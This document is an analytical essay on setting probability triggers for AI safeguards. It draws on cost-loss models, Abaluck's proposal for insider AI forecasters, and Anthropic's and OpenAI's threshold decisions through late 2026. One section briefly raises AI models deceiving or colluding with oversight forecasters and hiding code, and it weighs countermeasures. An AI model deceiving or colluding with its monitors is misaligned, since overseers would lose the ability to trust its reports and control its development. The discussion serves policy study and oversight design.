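
Thompson and Gibbins (2026), in *Managing basis risks effectively*, drew on 28 survey responses and six interviews with people who work on such schemes. They describe a trade-off between confidence and lead time: a forecast becomes more certain as the event approaches, but by the time it is certain enough, there may be too little time left to act. Tropical cyclones often allow only two or three days to act, which until recently was mostly too short. Agencies have now sped up their procedures enough to act in some cases. They could also accept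 a lower probability or wait for better forecasts, and Thompson and Gibbins suggest using low-confidence triggers for cheap steps that nobody will much regret if the event does not happen.

They also distinguish two reasons for acting in vain. A 75% forecast can be sound and the event still not happen, or the forecast itself can be wrong. Telling these apart takes a long record, which puts AI developers at a disadvantage. If an agency with a 50% trigger acted in vain six times in a row, it would have good reason to doubt its forecasts, since reliable ones would produce such a run less than 2% of the time. A team that acted on 5% probabilities would need about 81 false alarms in a row before it had equally good reason to doubt its own, and it will never see that many comparable cases.

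### Abaluck's AI forecasters inside the laboratories

In June, the economist Jason Abaluck proposed tying regulation to forecasts much more directly. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026), he objects that tests of achieved abilities may detect a danger only after it has arrived. He wants a government agency or its contractor to run several AI forecasters with read-only access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each would forecast the chance of specified disasters over the next one, three, six and twelve months if current plans went ahead. If the probabilities rose too high, the regulator would intervene, most naturally by pausing further development. Work could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had stayed low for a fixed period.

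The forecasts have to be as precise as a betting contract. In Abaluck's example, forecasters assume that OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 before June 2028 without enhanced biological safeguards. They then estimate the chance that an incident in which the model played a substantial part kills at least a million people by June 2029. Unlike AIRO's estimates, this kind of forecast doesn't depend on which safeguards the forecasters expect the company to build.

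A forecast of this kind is hard to check because its condition never comes true if the company adds safeguards. Abaluck would therefore test the forecasters on events that happen more often, such as release dates and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. In June, the best models were about as accurate as the median member of the public and less accurate than superforecasters, so he would supplement the models with human superforecasters until the models caught up. One model caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench in July.

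Abaluck considers a 10% chance of extinction within a year clearly unacceptable, but he does not set an exact trigger and says that lower probabilities need separate analysis. The cost-loss rule can help with that analysis. If each life is valued at $10 million, a disaster that kills a million people is a $10 trillion loss. A month's pause that cost $10 billion would then be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of the disaster by more than 0.1 percentage points.

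The test is whether a pause would reduce the risk by enough. A pause that lowered the risk from 2% to 1.95% would fail, while one that lowered it from 0.3% to 0.1% would pass. Abaluck accepts that forecasts of what a policy would change are more useful in principle, but thinks they would depend too much on the policy's details. So when his trigger is met, a regulator should act, but a pause may not be the right action.

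Combining several risks into one figure is also hard. One of Abaluck's suggestions is to use the largest risk. Five independent disasters with a 4% chance each would then be reported as a 4% risk, although the chance of at least one is 18%.

### Lost trust after false alarms

A low trigger works only if people keep responding to the warnings. Roulston and Smith included this in the cost-loss model by letting compliance fall as false alarms become more common. In their simplest version, forecasts are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and the share of people who obey a warning equals the probability at which forecasters issue it. If protection is cheap, the best trigger is about 58%, close to the 60% that Britain's Met Office used for early warnings of severe weather.

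At a cost-loss ratio of 5%, their formula gives an average loss of 48% of L with a 5% trigger and 32% with a 58% trigger. If everyone complied, the average loss with the 5% trigger would be about 5% of L. Raising the trigger removes a little over a third of the extra loss caused by disobedience, so keeping people's trust would be much better. The assumption that only 5% of people would obey is also severe. With more tolerant users the best trigger is lower, and for rare events and very intolerant users, raising it reduces the average loss by less than 5%.

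LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested whether fewer false alarms would help. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, his dissertation, gives the details. Students played managers who decided on each of 60 nights whether to salt the roads for $1,000 or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. A computer advised them, and some also saw the probability of frost. The best strategy was to salt whenever that probability reached 20%, but LeClerc gave different groups advice based on different triggers:

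| Trigger for advice to salt | False alarms, as a share of advice to salt | Expected cost a night, advice only | Expected cost a night, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 64% | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 60% | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 53% | $1,042 | $997 |

Raising the trigger from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to decisions, trust or compliance. Showing the probability alongside the 20% advice improved decisions and compliance. Always following that advice would have cost $920 a night, so showing the probability removed almost half of the avoidable loss.

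The experiment suggests publishing the probability with an AI warning, but it covered only false alarm rates from 53% to 68%, and warnings triggered at a 5% probability could have rates above 90%. A probability can also discourage people from acting. In an earlier experiment in the dissertation, students who saw a chance of frost of about 17% to 23% salted less often than those who saw only a temperature, although salting was the better choice. Readers may likewise dismiss a 6% chance that a model helps with biological weapons.

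LeClerc suggests expressing rare risks relative to their usual level, for example "six times the normal risk", but warns that this can make people too cautious. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* recommends presenting volcano alerts as periods of raised risk, like fire-danger ratings, so that a quiet week doesn't look like a failed prediction. It also notes that people later judged the 1976–77 evacuation at La Soufrière in the Caribbean justified, though no eruption followed.

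### Developers who game the evidence

A developer that loses money when a trigger fires has a reason to keep the estimated risk low. It can do this by overstating a test's sensitivity, even if it reports the result truthfully. If it claims that a test catches 80% of dangerous models when the test really catches 50%, a pass appears to leave a 2.4% risk instead of 5.8%, and the safeguards stay off. Outside auditors should therefore check a test's sensitivity as well as the score, for example by measuring how often it catches models that experts have already shown to be dangerous. There may be few such models for a new capability.

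Under Abaluck's proposal, a developer could hide information from the forecasters. He recommends audits of what the forecasters receive, heavy fines, loss of the right to train or release models, and criminal liability. A fine deters a company only if the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught exceeds what the company would save by hiding information. If a company would lose $2 billion from a pause and had a 20% chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $10 billion. Staff might also stop writing down their worries, which is harder to prosecute than deleting a file.

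AI models could also deceive the forecasters or collude with them. Abaluck would use forecasters from different developers, hide from each laboratory which ones are monitoring it, and run them in secure environments that release only probabilities and sealed explanations. He concedes that nobody can entirely prevent models from hiding code. Different forecasters may also share training data and blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

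### Thresholds rewritten as they come near

A developer can also change the rule. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) expects that if a model crosses a company's threshold in a way that seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects companies to act on an obviously dangerous model even if it technically stays below the threshold, and he thinks their recent decisions have mostly been good. But he objects that a commitment is useful only if the company keeps it when it would rather not.

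He would let companies change their rules, because a company that could never loosen a rule would avoid writing strict ones. But he wants a much higher bar for changes, especially when a crossing is imminent, and thinks companies should accept some real disadvantages from rules they have come to consider mistaken. One way to raise the bar would be to apply a looser threshold only to models whose training begins after the change. That would remove the temptation to rewrite a rule for a model about to be released, though a company that foresaw a crossing a year ahead could still rewrite the rule in time.

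Pistillo proposes that standards bodies, rather than individual companies, agree on a list of "precursory capabilities", the simpler abilities that make up a dangerous one, and that every company's policy refer to it. A company could then no longer quietly redefine what it was testing for. But standards bodies work by consensus, which takes time, so the list could be hard to correct if models became dangerous in a way it didn't cover.

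Stating the trigger as a probability makes it easy to see when a company raises it. A company that went from 5% to 20% would be acting as if starting safeguards a month late were 4 times as bad as starting them a month early, instead of 19 times, and outsiders could ask why. It could weaken the policy just as much, but less visibly, by keeping the 5% and narrowing the description of the capability.

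## How companies have acted before a threshold was confirmed

Anthropic and OpenAI have both imposed safeguards when they suspected that a model had crossed a threshold but couldn't confirm it. An outsider can judge such a decision by what the company knew, which error it feared, what it did and what drawbacks that had. Whether the model later proved to have crossed the threshold matters less, because a 10% chance that it had may have been worth acting on even if it hadn't.

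### Two biological precautions in 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, under ASL-3, its name for a stricter set of protections against misuse and theft. The company said it had not determined whether the model had crossed its biological threshold, but that it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had done for every earlier model. Once management had made that judgment, the policy then in force required the stricter protections.

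The safeguards had modest drawbacks. When Anthropic's researchers tested an early version of the classifiers in January 2025, it refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%. Anthropic could loosen or remove a classifier later if it proved unnecessary.

Anthropic had made the ASL-3 security standard easier to meet eight days before the release. The change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records that from May 14, 2025, the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. That is a reasonable argument about this danger, but when a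 company changes a standard just before having to meet it, outsiders can't easily tell whether the company was fixing a mistake or making compliance easier for itself.

On July 17, 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, and treated it as "High" in biology and chemistry. OpenAI defined High as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this and called the decision precautionary. Its framework required safeguards once the model was classified as High, but the classification was a judgment, and OpenAI could have decided against it.

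Both companies may have acted early, since Active Site's trial that summer found no clear benefit for novices in the laboratory. But if failing to act after a threshold is crossed is 19 times as bad as acting when it hasn't been, acting would have been right at any probability of a crossing above 5%, so the trial doesn't show that either company made a mistake. Neither company published its probability, so outsiders can't tell whether it acted on a 6% chance or a 40% one.

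### OpenAI's delay of Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability. The Critical level also covers development, so filtering the finished product would not have been enough. OpenAI paid for extra monitoring and delayed the model's release and parts of its development.

If OpenAI had waited until September 1, when it concluded that Astra met the threshold, it would have developed a model with Critical capability under weaker controls for up to 25 more days. The August decision looks good in hindsight, but it wouldn't have been a bad one even if OpenAI had found that Astra fell short.

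The decision partly shows how OpenAI weighed the errors. In the worked example, withholding a model was worthwhile only above a 60% chance of danger, because the loss from withholding it was so large relative to the harm prevented. A company that accepts a delay when it merely "cannot rule out" a capability must either think the capability fairly likely or consider the harm many times larger than the loss from waiting, but OpenAI didn't say which was true in its case.

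### A threshold for the speed of progress

OpenAI had a particular model that it could test. Anthropic's automated-research threshold is harder to check because one of the two ways of meeting it concerns the speed of progress across many models. Version 3.4 of the policy sets three conditions for this route:

- Anthropic has to "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at double the earlier rate. It compares the pace both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
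- Automation of research or engineering must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. More staff or more computing power would not count.
- If the trend continues, it must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Anthropic clarified in July 2026 that AI could double the pace of progress, compared with a world without AI, and still not cross the threshold. For example, effective compute might have grown 9-fold a year in the past but would now grow only 3-fold without AI's help, because good ideas have become harder to find. If AI keeps growth at 9-fold, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because progress is no faster than before and there is no obvious reason to expect it to speed up. The company says it wants to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and admits that this has proved difficult to define.

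Doubling the pace of overall progress takes far more than doubling what researchers get done, and Cotra (2026) estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Effective compute is the product of computing power and better algorithms. In Anthropic's illustration, each triples in a normal year, so effective compute grows 9-fold, and doubling that pace means growing 81-fold in a year. If computing power still only triples, algorithms must improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times the normal pace.

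She then assumes that researchers' labour and the computing power for their experiments are equally important. In that case, labour must speed up by the square of the gain in algorithms, or 4 to 9 times. Because faster research also uses up easy ideas sooner, she raises the figure to perhaps 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is consistent with her estimate, though such self-reports are a poor check on a simple model.

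Under the same assumptions, doubling researchers' productivity would speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.4 and overall progress by about 21%. Anthropic reworded the threshold in April because "doubling the rate of progress" had been misread as doubling productivity. Readers who made that mistake would therefore have expected the threshold to be met much sooner.

### The staff survey of February 2026

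In February 2026, Anthropic said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold. Most of its tests had become too easy for them. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

Sixteen answers are too few to rule out that a sizable minority of the company's researchers believed the model was capable enough. If 17% had believed this, a random sample of 16 would still have included none of them about one time in 20. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Staff can also all make the same mistake, and earlier research by METR had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

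In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but it found the evidence in the report inadequate and would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. It was persuaded by evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Six months later, Anthropic judged that the threshold had been met in this way. METR had recommended reporting leading indicators, which change before the effect appears in finished models. A company that feared recognizing the threshold too late would also have wanted them.

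### An acceleration just below two

By August, Anthropic had such indicators. According to Zinner, Anthropic wrote in the public version of that month's risk report that they pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less confident private version, with a central estimate just under 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded 2.

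METR read the private version and calculated from Anthropic's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. At that pace, progress that used to take two years would take one year and less than a week. METR reasonably thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two", because the latter could mean 1.2 or 1.97, which planners with a high cost ratio would treat very differently.

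METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe and called it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

METR published a second study that day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October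 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4.

The table translates these figures into time, and into growth in effective compute. It assumes that benchmark scores keep step with the logarithm of effective compute and that growth used to be 9-fold a year:

| Estimate | Pace compared with before | Time for two years' worth of earlier progress | Growth in a year |
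|---|---|---|---|
| METR, all developers included | 1.4 | 17.1 months | 22-fold |
| METR, low end of the interval | 1.5 | 16.0 months | 27-fold |
| METR, central estimate for October | 1.9 | 12.6 months | 65-fold |
| METR, from the private August report | 1.97 | 12.2 months | 76-fold |
| Anthropic's threshold | 2.0 | 12.0 months | 81-fold |
| METR, high end of the interval | 2.8 | 8.6 months | 470-fold |

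Treated as a rough probability distribution, the interval gives a little under a 40% chance that benchmark progress had at least doubled. At that probability, preparing for a crossing makes sense if being late is more than about 1.6 times as bad as being early. The dispute over whether the true figure was 1.9 or 2.0 therefore matters for the policy's wording, but hardly at all for deciding whether to prepare.

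The choice of baseline could matter more. Anthropic was fairly confident that progress had sped up in 2025 for reasons other than AI, although it thought AI had since become a key factor in sustaining the faster pace. If the pace had already risen to 1.3 times METR's baseline without significant help from AI, and had stayed there for three generations of models, Anthropic would compare today's pace with that faster one under its policy. The pace would then have to reach 2.6 times METR's baseline to meet the threshold. If the faster period was too short to count, 2.0 times would be enough. METR guesses that AI now causes about 80% of the acceleration, but the measurements behind that guess are secret.

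Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, concluded that the threshold had already been crossed. She was describing the situation in November, so both she and the researchers who doubted a crossing by July 15 could be right.

Outsiders relying on released models would have noticed the change late. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at the public models could see steady progress apart from a single jump with Mythos. Anthropic's published estimates rose from at least 1.5 in late September to about 1.7 in a later system card (the safety report for a model), and METR reached 1.9 by including recent internal models. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

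### Three versions of a prospectus

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, so it also had to describe these risks to investors. In the first version of its prospectus, filed on October 26, it warned that it might recognise a significant acceleration only afterwards. On November 2 it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it said it had determined that the threshold was met, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. It also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

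The day before, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that the two statements are consistent, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

Anthropic might not want to wait for observed progress because measurements lag behind changes in pace. If the pace of progress doubled overnight and the company measured it as an average over the past twelve months, the average would be 1.5 times the old pace after six months and would take a full year to double. A shorter window would reduce this lag, but it wouldn't remove the delay between doing the research and testing the resulting model.

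If the crossing happened by July 15, Anthropic took at least 118 days to declare it. At double the earlier pace, effective compute would have grown about fourfold in that time. The 2025 policy had required a full assessment after that much growth.

"Observe or expect" is better than "observe" for safeguards that take months to build, but it is less cautious than the "cannot rule out" rule that applied to Claude Opus 4. People usually say they "expect" something when they think it more likely than not, and a 50% trigger suits a planner who considers acting too late and acting too early equally bad. Under "cannot rule out", Anthropic's private remark that a factor above 2 was plausible would have triggered the safeguards in August, about three months before the determination. Anthropic could close this gap by stating the probability and date it has in mind. The prospectus doesn't specify which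 future models the company means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

Publishing the determination in a prospectus may also have influenced its wording. Investors can sue a company that leaves a known risk out of its prospectus, but they seldom have grounds to sue over a warning that proves unnecessary. The company therefore has a reason to warn early that it lacks when writing a voluntary risk report. But a claim of accelerating research can also attract investors, so the determination isn't purely against the company's interest. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination on Anthropic's news or policy pages.

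### The forecasts behind the determination

Because Anthropic based its determination on expectations, its forecasts are the most important evidence. METR says the material it could not discuss because of Anthropic's redactions included forecasts of future models' scores, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but not most of the evidence it had found most informative.

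Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a real concern, since helping a less careful competitor would make AI cross dangerous thresholds sooner. But some forecasts reveal much less than others. Anthropic could publish its probability that progress will double by a certain month without saying which training methods it expects to produce the gain. Readers could then at least compare the forecast with what happens.

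Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for giving METR access and wished it had redacted less. He also endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company for the full report. METR's access was also limited. It worked from records and interviews without trying the unreleased models, and Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities before METR reached a conclusion.

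### What meeting the threshold required

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to pause. Version 3.4 attaches the following measures to it:

| Measure | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Ambitious security research, central logs of all critical AI development, regular checks of the models' behaviour and stronger internal attempts to break the safeguards | When the threshold is met, as the company's own plan |
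| Review of a Risk Report by at least one outside expert | When the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version omits information needed to judge the risk |
| Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | When Anthropic has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will |
| Delay until its protections match those of its competitors | When it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument |
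| A serious effort to match a competitor's better safeguard, with no promise of delay | When the safeguard is a significant improvement and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor |

The first row addresses a danger that Anthropic describes in its prospectus, that people may lose track of parts of a research process that AI increasingly runs. Logs and behaviour checks are sensible early measures because they would be useful even if the acceleration faded. They take time to build, and declaring the threshold met before the evidence is conclusive lets the company start sooner.

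The second and third rows depend on a definition that does not fit the November determination well. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the automated-research threshold. Anthropic has declared the threshold met based on future models, while saying that its newest released model has not crossed it. A sceptical reader could argue that no existing model is highly capable, so the requirement for outside review has not yet come into force. Anthropic has said it is still evaluating the implications of its determination, and it would be useful to settle first whether the requirement applies.

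The policy recommends much stricter standards for the industry as a whole. At this threshold, every developer should be able to argue convincingly that neither its own staff, including the chief executive, nor even a leading state could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it can't commit to meeting these standards alone.

Because the determination required so little, Anthropic gave up little by making it early. Mowshowitz had predicted that companies would rewrite thresholds as they came near, and Anthropic did revise this one in April and July. It then declared the revised threshold met, which counts against the simplest version of his prediction. But in February it had already dropped its promise to pause, so the declaration could no longer show whether it would keep a burdensome commitment.

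### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause alone

Anthropic's earlier policies limited the risk from its own models regardless of what its competitors did. The company dropped this approach because it thinks that pausing alone could leave the world less safe. The least careful developers could then set the pace, and careful developers could be unable to do safety research on the most advanced models.

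This argument can reverse the conclusion of the earlier example, in which withholding a dangerous model cost $60 million a month and prevented $100 million of harm a month. If a competitor will release an equally dangerous model in two months, holding back the first one prevents no further harm after that. A six-month pause would then cost $360 million and prevent only $200 million of harm, so it wouldn't be worthwhile even if the model were certainly dangerous. If the competitor were a year behind, the same pause would prevent $600 million of harm.

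The argument is weaker for automated research. The leading company also sets the pace of the field, because competitors copy its methods and speed up to keep up with it. If it paused, they could slow down too, and a public promise to pause might make it easier for others to promise the same. Anthropic accepts part of this reasoning by committing to delay when it is clearly ahead.

The condition for that delay reverses the burden of proof Anthropic used in 2025, when it acted on ASL-3 because it could not rule out the danger. It now promises to delay only if it can rule out a close competitor. If it were 80% sure that no competitor was close, it would probably still lack the "clear evidence" that the policy demands. If clear evidence means 90% confidence, Anthropic is treating a needless pause as nine times as bad as a failure to pause when it is ahead. Competitors keep their unreleased models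 secret, so such evidence will be scarce.

Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears, in which it pauses while reckless competitors continue, had not yet arisen when it changed the policy. It considered the situation likely enough to prepare for, so here too it acted on a forecast, but the error it wanted to avoid was pausing too readily.

Critics have focused on the promise Anthropic dropped. techtrenches.dev's *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* calls it the one commitment that really bound the company, and notes that after dropping it, Anthropic raised money at a higher valuation than OpenAI's and filed to sell shares. This sequence shows that the company had a financial interest in the change, but not that this interest caused it. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter limits on advanced AI, had complained before the change that the industry lacked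 credible plans. Its July 2025 AI Safety Index gave no company more than a D for planning against existential risks, although several expected to build human-level AI within a decade.

### Models held back by choice

Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even when its policy doesn't require it. In August it reported that it had no plan to release "Model 2", an internal system that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) adds that the company was not slowing development in general. Anthropic had also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

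The policy did not require Anthropic to withhold Model 2 at that level of risk. Meeting the automated-research threshold in November did not require it to stop releasing models either, unless one of the two scenarios for delay applied. Outside those scenarios, management decides whether to halt the general release of new advanced models, as in the halt announced on November 30. Management can therefore reverse such a halt without amending the policy or explaining which evidence has changed.

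Such a halt mainly protects against misuse by outsiders, and it means lost sales for the developer and lost benefits for users. It does much less to reduce the danger covered by the automated-research threshold, because a model kept inside the company can still help build its successor. METR's figures illustrate the difference, since the unreleased models made the acceleration visible. To slow its models' work on their successors, a developer would have to limit how much research they do or how much computing power they get for it. Version 3.4 commits Anthropic to neither limit unless it is clearly ahead or all its close competitors are demonstrably safe.
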